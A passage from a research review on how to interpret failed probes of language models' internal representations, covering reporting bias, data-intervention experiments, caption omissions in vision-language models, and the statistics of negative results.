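Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reduced the computation needed by repeating only a short stretch of training. They picked facts that OLMo 2 models first got right at the end of a stretch and kept getting right afterwards. Then they went back to the start of the stretch, replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer with an unrelated one, and repeated the training. They did this at two points in training for a 1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model, with five runs each time.

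Accuracy on the chosen facts fell while accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the documents that mentioned both terms had helped the model learn the chosen facts. But accuracy on them was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was between 17% and 44% of the text. In the reverse experiment, moving documents with both terms from the next stretch of text into the current one made the model learn facts earlier.

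The researchers rewrote only one stretch of the training data, so some of what survived could have come from earlier training. Other documents may also have contained indirect evidence.

The same method worked for an association that text mostly implies. The models tended to interpret "she" or "he" according to which sex usually does a job. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the pronouns that matched the stereotype in documents that mentioned these jobs. The documents didn't have to state that most people in the job were men or women, or even use the pronoun for someone in that job. Retraining on the changed text reduced the bias in both models.

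In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed sentences bearing on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, from all the Persian text the model saw. They then tested the model in Persian by having it choose among five similar answers.

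| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without a random selection of other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The last row is a useful control. Removing almost as much text at random did no harm, so the drop to 32.4% came from losing evidence about the facts. (The original English model scored 26.0% in Persian, and guessing would score 20%.)

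Removing the sentences that contain both terms lowered the model's score by 6.6 points, less than half the 14.2-point drop from removing every mention of the subject. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model also learns from documents that give the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. Whether or not they are right, counting only sentences that contain both terms would have missed much of the evidence. So a researcher who finds few sentences containing both "banana" and "yellow" should hesitate to conclude that the text contains little evidence that bananas are yellow.

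Deletion is harder to use for everyday facts. Removing every mention of bananas from a corpus would also remove text about peeling, buying and baking with them, so a model trained on what remained might fail for many reasons. Deleting all the evidence that people breathe would require deleting most writing about people.

### Stating a fact in different words

A model may also fail to use a fact that its training text states many times. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of these people. They then trained the models further to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half.

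When each person had one biography, the models learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, and very badly on most of the rest. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear probe to predict a person's employer from the model's representation at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, roughly what guessing would give, until just before the employer's name, where it was nearly always right. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, it was right nearly 100% of the time from the first point they tested, before the text had given any of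 the six facts.

The models with one biography had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, such as the birth date and the university, instead of connecting it with the person's name. This explains why they did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

The experiment shows that a probe can fail even when a fact appears hundreds of times in the training data and the model can reproduce it. Suppose "yellow banana" appears mostly in one song that thousands of websites have copied. A model might complete the lyric correctly even though its representation of "banana" contains no information about yellow. A researcher should therefore count the different contexts in which a fact appears, as well as its total mentions. She can also give the model the start of any sentence that she knows appears often in the training data, and probe the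 representation just before the fact.

Two other results suggest that a model may be able to use a fact whose wording varies little, if it has learned from other examples how to retrieve facts of that kind. Giving varied biographies to only some of the people considerably improved answers about the others. Models that had seen one biography per person also correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the second half of the people, if questions about the first half were part of their training from the start. This would help a model answer questions about the colour of bananas if its training text often gives the colours of other fruit.

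These people's details were random, so the models could not infer an employer from anything else. Everyday facts usually come with more hints. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models built like BERT could not retrieve most facts in this way, even with varied biographies, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words. That limit can't explain BERT's mistakes about colours, because colour names are single words.

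### Adding what writers leave out

The most direct test of reporting bias would add the facts that writers leave out to a model's training text. Shwartz and Choi came close with extra training on Wikipedia's colour sentences, which raised the larger BERT's score from 56.4% to 70.1%. They concluded that more exposure can correct a model's confusion between similar colours.

But BERT had already trained on Wikipedia, including these sentences, so the extra training didn't supply missing text. At least part of the gain probably came from learning what kind of answer to give. Before the extra training, the right colour ranked 40th on average among BERT's answers. Only eleven colours were on the list, so the model must often have ranked words that weren't colours above the right one. Afterwards, the right colour's average rank was between first and second. The model also learned the sentences'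 bias towards green bananas. The experiment shows that a model's answers follow the text it trains on, but it doesn't show that missing text caused the original mistakes.

More recent work has deliberately added unstated information to training text. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a finished text leaves out much of the thinking behind it. They had GPT-4o-mini read web pages about mathematics and write out the background knowledge and reasoning steps that each passage took for granted. They then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the pages together with these additions.

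A model trained on pages to which GPT-4o-mini had added unstated background solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a collection of difficult school mathematics, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the same amount of the original text. But a model trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages scored 19.4%, so most of the gain came from having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the text at all. The remaining six points are better evidence that the unstated background helped, although GPT-4o-mini may have put more of its own mathematics into the additions than into the paraphrases.

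*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses a very similar prompt, which also asks for missing background knowledge. The method could work for everyday facts, since a model could add a description of the bananas to a banana bread recipe. But textbooks explain mathematical background at length, and a model asked to fill the gaps in a recipe may leave out the same obvious things as a human writer.

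Another test varies how much of the training text describes the visible world. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label passages that name visible things, describe properties such as colour and shape, or explain where things are. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on mixtures in which these passages made up from 0% to 100% of the text. Then they connected each model to an image-processing network, trained the two together on pictures, and tested them with questions about other pictures.

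A small amount of descriptive text helped considerably, but more added little. Reasoning text, such as code and mathematics, continued to help until it made up about 75% of the total. In a finer search, the best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% descriptive text. But all the mixtures in that search scored between 30.7% and 32.7%, and the researchers used only one random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

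This fits the idea that a model needs only some text about appearance, rather than text in proportion to how often people see things. It doesn't test individual facts, though. The models had trained on pictures before they were tested, so they could have learned the colour of bananas from those. The mixture without descriptive passages may also have contained passing mentions of colours.

### Captions that leave out position, number, negation and time

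Kamath and colleagues come closest to testing the whole argument that models fail because of what people leave out. They studied models that process images and captions, and tested the models' answers rather than probing their representations.

They chose four kinds of information that they expected captions to omit: where things are, how many there are, what is absent or untrue, and what happens before or after the moment pictured. They searched COCO's captions and the training data of three model families for words such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". They corrected each count by checking a sample of 100 matches against the pictures.

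| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, captions from the web | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO, captions by paid writers | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training data for LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data for Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions.

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote much of the data for LLaVA-1.5, with instructions to include the number of objects and their positions. It used counting and position words more often than COCO's writers did, but many of its descriptions were wrong, for example placing an object on the left when it was on the right. Having a language model write the missing information therefore doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

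The researchers then tested models on pictures. In the position test, a model had to decide whether one household object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. In the time test, it had to choose between captions such as one placing a scene before an event and one placing it after. People got essentially everything right. Here are the scores of some of the models, in per cent:

| | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
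|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

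OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, scored highest relative to chance on number, which is also the most common of the four in LAION's captions. That fits the explanation that missing text caused the failure, though the pictures in the counting test also came from LAION. On negation it scored below chance because it handled captions as if the word "not" were absent. Three of the four captions in each question negated something true of the object, so a model that does this will usually pick one of those.

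#### More data of the same kind

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale would solve the problem by comparing 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. Larger models and more data did not improve performance on position or time, and improved it very little on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation if the trend continued, which they acknowledge it might not.

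They also tested a version of OpenCLIP whose training included captions translated into English from other languages. It did worse than the ordinary version on everything except negation, and they conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out. But they didn't count what the translated captions contained, and one model's scores can't establish that conclusion on their own.

The results leave some doubt about whether missing text was the main cause. About 0.1% of LAION's roughly 2 billion captions describe a position, which is about 2 million captions. That is far more than the few thousand co-occurrences that were enough for the facts about names in Merullo and colleagues' study. The tasks are very different, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

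The way CLIP trains may be part of the explanation. It learns to match each picture with its own caption from a batch of many. If only one picture in the batch shows a cat and a dog, the model can match it to "a cat to the left of a dog" without using the word "left". Kamath and colleagues make this point, which suggests that CLIP might learn little about position even from captions that mention it often. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo learn to produce text one word at a time, so they have to predict "left" or "right" whenever it appears. They did much better on position, but they also trained on more text that mentions it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text.

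#### Asking people to write differently

The study's clearest experiment tests why captions leave information out. Kamath and colleagues gave paid writers the same 100 COCO photographs with one of four sets of instructions: those used for COCO, those for LLaVA-1.5, those for PixMo (the captions in Molmo's training data), or new ones that asked for all four kinds of information. They counted by hand how many captions out of 100 included each kind.

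| Captions that mention | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's instructions | PixMo's instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same, so the instructions must account for most of the rise in captions that use negation, from 2 to 52, and in captions that mention time, from 2 to 44. People can evidently describe these things but leave them out when nobody asks. This is strong evidence for reporting bias in captions.

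Asking for longer captions did not supply enough of the missing text. When the researchers used COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, 10 of 50 captions mentioned position and 25 mentioned number, about twice the usual rate, but none mentioned negation or time.

Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to train a model from scratch on captions written under the new instructions. Instead they trained LLaVA-1.5 a little further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the new captions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. A copy trained on the same number of ordinary examples, 6.9% of which involved counting, scored 50.7%. (Their main results give the original model 48.9%, a small difference that they don't explain.)

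The second copy is the right comparison because it received the same amount of extra training. But the gain over that copy is only 3.7 points, or about 19 of 507 questions, and chance could produce a difference that large between two equally good models. The extra counting examples also came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions, rather than from the new captions. So the study shows that instructions change captions and suggests that more counting examples improve counting, but it doesn't test whether training on the new captions improves counting.

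### When scale helps

In the same study, closed models did well on several of the tests that OpenCLIP failed at every size. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on position, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97.0% on time. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do, but they do show that reporting bias doesn't make such skills impossible to learn.

The two results are compatible because the scaling test kept the kind of data the same. More web captions didn't help OpenCLIP much, but the makers of the closed models could also choose different data and training. Size alone probably doesn't explain the high scores, since Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3% on position, while an earlier Qwen model of about the same size scored 47.1%. Kamath and colleagues point to companies' efforts to collect data, but the companies haven't published enough to show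 how much of the improvement came from those efforts. On negation, GPT-4o scored 22.2% and o1 scored 64.7%, a difference that could equally come from o1's training in reasoning.

Scale helped more with colours. The largest text-only models learned many typical colours that smaller ones got wrong. Kamath and colleagues deliberately left colours out of their study, arguing that they are easier for a model that sees pictures because black looks much the same on a shoe and a horse, so the model can combine what it has learned about each word. "Before" has no constant appearance, since a scene before a football match looks very different from one before an exam.

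That argument applies only to models trained on pictures, but text-only models have a different advantage with colours. The usual colour of a banana is a general fact, and any text about bananas may contain a hint about it. A larger model trained on more text can learn from more of these hints. The position of a cat in one photograph is a fact about that photograph alone, so captions of other photographs contain no hints about it. More captions help only if some of them connect positions in the picture with words, and if training rewards the model for using that connection.

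### An experiment on everyday facts

None of these experiments changes how often the training text states an everyday fact and then probes the model's representations for that fact. A researcher could do this with an open model whose training text is public, starting with objects whose typical colours the probe gets wrong and dividing them at random into groups.

For the first group, she adds sentences to the training text that state each object's usual colour in varied wordings. For the second, she adds the same number of sentences about the objects without mentioning colour, in case more text about them is enough to improve the results. For a third, she adds only hints, such as "The banana had gone brown, so she threw it away". After training the model further, she applies a probe that was trained only on other objects.

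If the probe still fails on the first group, missing text was not the only obstacle. If it succeeds on the first group and fails on the second, the model can learn these colours and the probe can detect them, so more text would have prevented the failure. But that doesn't show that the original text had no evidence of the colours, because enough added sentences would probably teach the model even a false colour, such as that bananas are purple.

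To find out whether the original text had too little evidence, a researcher should vary the number of added sentences, perhaps from ten to ten thousand, and train a model from an early point each time. Suppose the probe starts to succeed after about 500 varied statements. If the original text contained only 20, missing text is a good explanation for the failure. If it already contained 5,000, she should look for another cause, such as repetitive wording or a larger number of sentences that state the wrong colour.

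## What a negative probing result supports

Few researchers can afford to retrain a model, so most have to interpret a failed probe using only the finished model, some text counts and the probe's score. The order in which they consider the four explanations matters, because it is too early to ask why a model lacks a fact before they know that it does, and they don't know that until they have shown that their test works and that other methods also fail to find the fact.

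### Ruling out the four explanations

| Explanation | What rules it out | What to write if nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| The test is flawed | People have checked the labels, the sample is large enough, and the probe detects a similar property that the model certainly has | "The test was inconclusive" |
| The model has the fact but the test missed it | Other layers, positions and kinds of probe fail too, and the model can't tell true statements of the fact from false ones | "This probe did not recover the fact" |
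| The model didn't learn a fact that its text contains | A thorough search finds almost no text that states or implies the fact | "The model probably lacks the fact, perhaps because it failed to learn it" |
| The text doesn't contain the fact | The search finds plenty of such text, or another model learned the fact from the same text | "The model probably lacks the fact, perhaps because writers leave it out" |

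Nobody can completely rule out that the test missed the fact, because there is always another probe to try. The other three possibilities are easier to settle.

*Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could find information in a language model about where an option it hadn't chosen would have led. The probe failed on the final test data. The researchers kept that result and then examined the probe on other data, where it couldn't reliably identify even things the prompt had stated outright. A simpler linear probe could read the model's choice almost perfectly, so the representations did contain related information. The original probe was bad at matching representations with arbitrary labels, which its task required. Its failure therefore isn't evidence for or against the model having information about where unchosen options would have led.

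An easier version of the same task makes a good control. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads about an ant moving around a grid, followed by a proposed final position. On long paths, a probe scored 0.58 at telling right positions from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. On short paths, it scored 0.70. The probing method can evidently detect whether a position is right when the model has worked it out, so the model probably hadn't worked out the final positions on long paths. But 0.70 is not a high score for the easy version, and the probe could have missed a fainter signal in the hard one.

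### Choosing the wording

A researcher can then choose the strongest wording for which she has the evidence.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This probe did not recover the property from layer 12" | The score, the baseline and the margin of error |
| "A linear probe can recover little or nothing about the property from these layers" | Checked labels, a successful control, and a margin of error that excludes a useful score |
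| "The model probably does not represent the property" | Failures of several different methods, each likely to have succeeded if the model had the property |
| "The model does not represent the property" | All of the above, and evidence of how the model produces its answers without it |

None of these wordings gives a cause. To add "because people rarely write it down", she needs a retraining experiment, or at least counts of how often facts appear in text that predict which ones the model lacks.

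The margin of error on a probe's score is often more informative than the conclusion that the probe failed. The auditor in Hai and Li's example got an AUC of 0.55 from 100 sentences. The standard error is about 0.058, so the true score could be from about 0.44 to 0.66. She can write that a probe like hers would probably score below 0.66 on similar text.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) is a good example of careful wording. Researchers tried to separate failures where a model has the answer but doesn't produce it from failures where it doesn't have the answer. Only one of eight probes did better than chance, about what eight tests would produce by luck. The English tests had only 18 to 41 examples of one kind of failure, and the paper calls the question "underpowered, not settled negative".

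A claim based on a failed probe should also name the models tested. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later criticised the study for using small models and only a few hundred cities, and in 2024 they reported that linear probes could recover coordinates from larger models. The 2021 finding is still true of the three models tested, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that language models in general don't represent geography.

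### How much a negative result should change the odds

A negative result is evidence against a model having some knowledge only if the test would probably have found it. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a positive result when the model lacks the knowledge. After a negative result,

new odds = old odds × (1 − power) / (1 − 0.05).

A negative result multiplies the odds that the model has the knowledge by the chance of a negative result if it does, divided by the chance of one if it doesn't. With a 5% false positive rate, that multiplier is 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42, at 60% power and 0.10 / 0.95, or 0.105, at 90% power.

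| Probability before the test | Power | Odds before | Multiplied by | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.105 | 9.5% |

Both researchers end up more than 90% sure that the model lacks the knowledge, but the one with the weaker test was already 80% sure before she ran it. If she had started at 50%, the test would have made her only about 70% sure.

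Reporting bias affects the probability we assign, before running a probe, that a model knows a fact. If hardly anyone writes that people have spleens, that probability should start lower, though hints in the text are a reason to raise it again. Neither changes the power of the test. A researcher who combines a weak test with a strong suspicion about the text may reach a reasonable conclusion, but she should say how much of it came from the suspicion, so that readers who started with a different probability can work out their own answer.

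The difference between the two tests comes mostly from sample size. By Hai and Li's formula, detecting a true AUC of 0.60 takes about 120 test examples for 60% power and about 285 for 90%. These figures assume a single held-out test sample. Pooling scores from cross-validation, as they did, requires about twice as many examples.

### The claim that text alone can't teach colour

*The World of an Octopus* started from the concern that training on text alone is inherently limited, and presented reporting bias as one of the causes. The colour tests do well on the first row of the procedure because the labels came from people and a probe succeeded on CLIP.

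The trouble comes further down. The largest text-only model had 1.5 billion parameters, so Paik and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had failed to learn something their text contained. "Inherently" is a claim about every text-only model, including ones that nobody had built yet, and the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM overturned it for typical colours the following year. Even a moderately larger model could do better than text counts. Liu and colleagues also tested T5, a Google model, and its 3-billion-parameter version chose the right colour for 44.3% of all 521 objects, compared with 36.3% for the counts. (The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 managed only 33.6% with the same prompt, so size wasn't the only thing that mattered.)

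The evidence in 2021 supported only the narrower claim that text-only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters predicted typical colours about as well as text counts did. The later success is also limited because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model could match objects with eleven colour words without capturing how colours relate to each other, such as scarlet being a kind of red.

### Unstated norms and tests for prejudice

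In *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, OPT and Llama 2 models to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then tested them on sentences that differed only in the ethnic group mentioned. In one set, a definition of a cartoonist became a definition of a white cartoonist, an Asian cartoonist and so on. Most of the models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than they did for the average group. This result surprised the researchers, who attribute it to reporting bias.

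Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people. Much English text comes from places where most people are white, and writers there tend to mention a person's race only when the person is not white. A sentence that calls a cartoonist white is therefore unlike the text the models learned from, and the models may handle it badly for that reason.

The test did find a difference, and the models had extra training, so this isn't a failed probe. But the same problem could easily produce a negative result. Suppose a model's error rate rises by five percentage points on sentences that say someone is white, because such sentences are unusual, and by five points on sentences about Black people, because of prejudice. An auditor who compares the two groups will find no difference and may report that the model is unbiased.

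The hypothesis is plausible but untested, as Kohankhaki and colleagues say themselves. They support it with earlier work in which text that didn't state an ethnicity had much more positive sentiment than text about white people. But RoBERTa and Llama 2 made similar errors on some sentences about African Americans, whose race writers do tend to mention, which counts against the hypothesis. Prejudice could explain those errors, but then the same pattern would have two different causes. The errors about white people could also arise because writers may call someone white mainly when they are discussing racism, so a model could learn to associate the word with negative text. That would still be a result of what writers leave out, but the errors would come from a learned association rather than from the phrase being unfamiliar.

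One way to separate these explanations is to test other traits that writers take for granted, using phrases such as "a right-handed cartoonist". People seldom write this, but it has no connection with racism. If the models also tend to classify sentences about right-handed cartoonists as negative, unfamiliar wording becomes the better explanation. Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that these models make more of these errors when a sentence calls someone white, possibly because such sentences are unusual.

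### The claim that models don't encode truthfulness

Developers want to detect a model's false answers by probing its representations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, conclude that this approach is fundamentally limited because models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states".

They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 12,000 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They divided the wrong answers into those that drew on what the model had learned about the subject, such as "Chicago" for Obama, and those that had little to do with the subject. They then used probes to distinguish right answers from each kind of wrong answer. The table shows the AUC of the best probe for each model.

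| | Errors unrelated to the subject | Errors related to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.63 |

With 200 right and 200 wrong answers in each test, the standard error for a probe that only guesses is about 0.029. The score of 0.69 is more than six standard errors above chance, so the probe detected some difference between right and wrong answers. The result is negative only in the sense that the probe did much worse on one kind of error than on the other.

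The unrelated errors are a weak control because they mostly involved obscure subjects. For Llama, a subject's Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the model was familiar with the name.

Other methods might also do better on the related errors. The best probes read only the last layer, and another layer often works better. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that models encode truthfulness in two ways, one that depends on information passing from the question to the answer and one that depends on the answer the model has written. A probe at the end of the prompt would miss the second. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probes didn't identify a reliable direction for truth, but a redesigned probe found separate signals for true statements,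 false statements and statements that are neither.

The score of 0.69 is hard to interpret even if no better probe exists. Under the assumptions of Hai and Li's formula, either a very clear signal in about 21% of the answers or a weak signal in all of them would produce it. The score also doesn't show that Llama encodes truthfulness. In *Knowing Without Naming*, probes that predicted a model's failures scored between 0.58 and 0.72, but the failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted those failures better, at 0.86 to 0.93. Those probes mostly detected how hard the question was.

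Cheang and colleagues' results support the claim that, in two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these probes only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones that draw on the same knowledge. That is enough to support their practical warning that such probes would miss many errors, but not to justify the words "do not encode". The paper's later title more cautiously says that internal states "mainly reflect" knowledge recall.

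### Reporting bias as an excuse

A researcher can also be too forgiving of a model's failures. Someone convinced that a model understands anatomy can explain away a failed prompt test by saying that people rarely write about spleens. If a probe fails too, they can say it was too small or was applied to the wrong layer. Each excuse may be correct, but if they accept one for every failure, no result could show that the model lacks the knowledge.

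Reporting bias is especially convenient because it can excuse two opposite claims. One is that the model never learned about spleens because the text leaves them out, and the other is that it did learn about them but doesn't mention them because people don't. The predictions differ. If the model has learned the fact, it should be able to tell "A trout has a spleen" from "A wasp has a spleen", and a probe trained on other organs should have a good chance of succeeding. Anyone who offers either explanation should say beforehand which of these results would count against it.

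Someone who believes a model has a piece of knowledge may dismiss a failed probe by saying the test had too little power to detect it. If the test would have failed whether or not the model had the knowledge, its failure doesn't change the odds that the model has it, but those original odds aren't evidence for the belief either. To support the belief, the believer has to name a test with enough power and run it.

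Claims that a model knows more than it shows also need controls. In the standard setting, where a model writes an answer and a probe judges whether it is correct, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the model's representations. A probe can therefore succeed in this setting without detecting any hidden knowledge.

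### When repeated failures are evidence of absence

*Representation in large language models* (2025) compares a small probe with a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but if the child gets stuck, the adult may still succeed. Likewise, one failed probe is poor evidence that the network can't use some information. According to the paper, however, if all the attempted probes fail, that is strong evidence that the information is absent, though later work could overturn this conclusion.

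The strength of the evidence from several failed probes depends on how much the probes differ. Suppose a model that has a fact stores it in a form that a linear probe can read 70% of the time. The probe has 90% power for facts stored that way and does no better than chance otherwise. If the probability that the model has the fact starts at 50%, one failure lowers it to about 27%. Two more failures of the same kind of probe, on fresh samples, lower it only to 23%, because if the model does have the fact, it probably stores it in a form that no linear probe can read. If the first failure is instead followed by the failure of a different method, one with 90% power whichever form the fact is stored in, the probability drops to about 4%.

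The case for absence is strongest when researchers can also show how the model does the task without the information. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep a running record of what is in every box. The models were given descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move some of them. Linear probes for the location of every mentioned object, applied at the last word of the prompt, were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box that the prompt asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

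These probes alone wouldn't settle the question. A score above chance suggests that the model holds some information about the other boxes, and it could spread its record over several words or store it nonlinearly. But Tang and colleagues also traced how CodeLlama 13B finds its answer. Once the prompt names a box, parts of the network retrieve the objects put in it from the earlier text. When an object is removed, the model marks it in a way that suppresses it everywhere, not just in that box. They used this to predict new kinds of mistakes and then found them in the models' answers. A model that kept an accurate record of every box should not make those mistakes, so they are much better evidence against such a record than the low probe scores.

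Nobody has done the same for an everyday fact such as having a spleen. A comparable experiment might show that a model answers questions about organs based only on whether the animal resembles a mammal. Researchers could then use this to predict which fish the model gets wrong.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe may succeed even though the model never uses the information it detects. Whether the model knows the fact in that case is partly a philosophical dispute, and the answer affects what a negative result has to show.

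On one view, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that probes matter on such theories because they test whether a model's internal states carry information about the world. On these theories, a single successful probe can refute a claim that a model lacks a representation, whatever the model does with the information.

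Others require more. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* drops the last criterion but also requires that the information play a causal role in the model's behaviour. It objects to using a single task to decide whether a model represents a property, since a map of Toronto should help its owner travel between any two parts of the city.

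The two views lead to different conclusions about real cases. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on a task where a model often gave a wrong answer when there were competing candidates. On the questions it got wrong, a linear probe on the final layer still found the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a similar result from early in training. A probe could tell from the representations of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own predictions did not yet reflect this.

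If a representation only has to carry information, both models represented the answer, but if the model also has to use that information, they didn't yet, or not on those questions. Requiring use has the advantage that a representation then helps explain what the model does. But information the model isn't using now may still matter, since Pythia came to use it after more training. For safety purposes, a developer who wants to know what a model might do after further training should care about both the information it contains and the information it uses.

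For an everyday fact, a report is clearer if it gives the two results separately, as in "a probe can recover which animals have spleens, but we found no sign that the model uses this when it answers questions". The second result needs as much care as any other negative result. A common test is to delete the direction a probe found and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can mislead, because the deletion also damages any correlated features that the probe relied on. In their experiments, models that had never used a property still lost accuracy after its supposed removal. In the worst case, the deletion damages only the other features and leaves the property intact, so unchanged answers don't prove that the model ignores the property either.

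Changing the information to a specific wrong value is a better test, as Merullo and colleagues did when they edited a model's representation of which instrument a musician plays. If a researcher edits the representation of a trout so that the probe reads "no spleen", a model that uses this information should start to answer that trout have no spleen, while its answers about gills stay the same. If its answers about spleens don't change, the researcher should try the same kind of edit on a fact that the model certainly uses before concluding anything about spleens.
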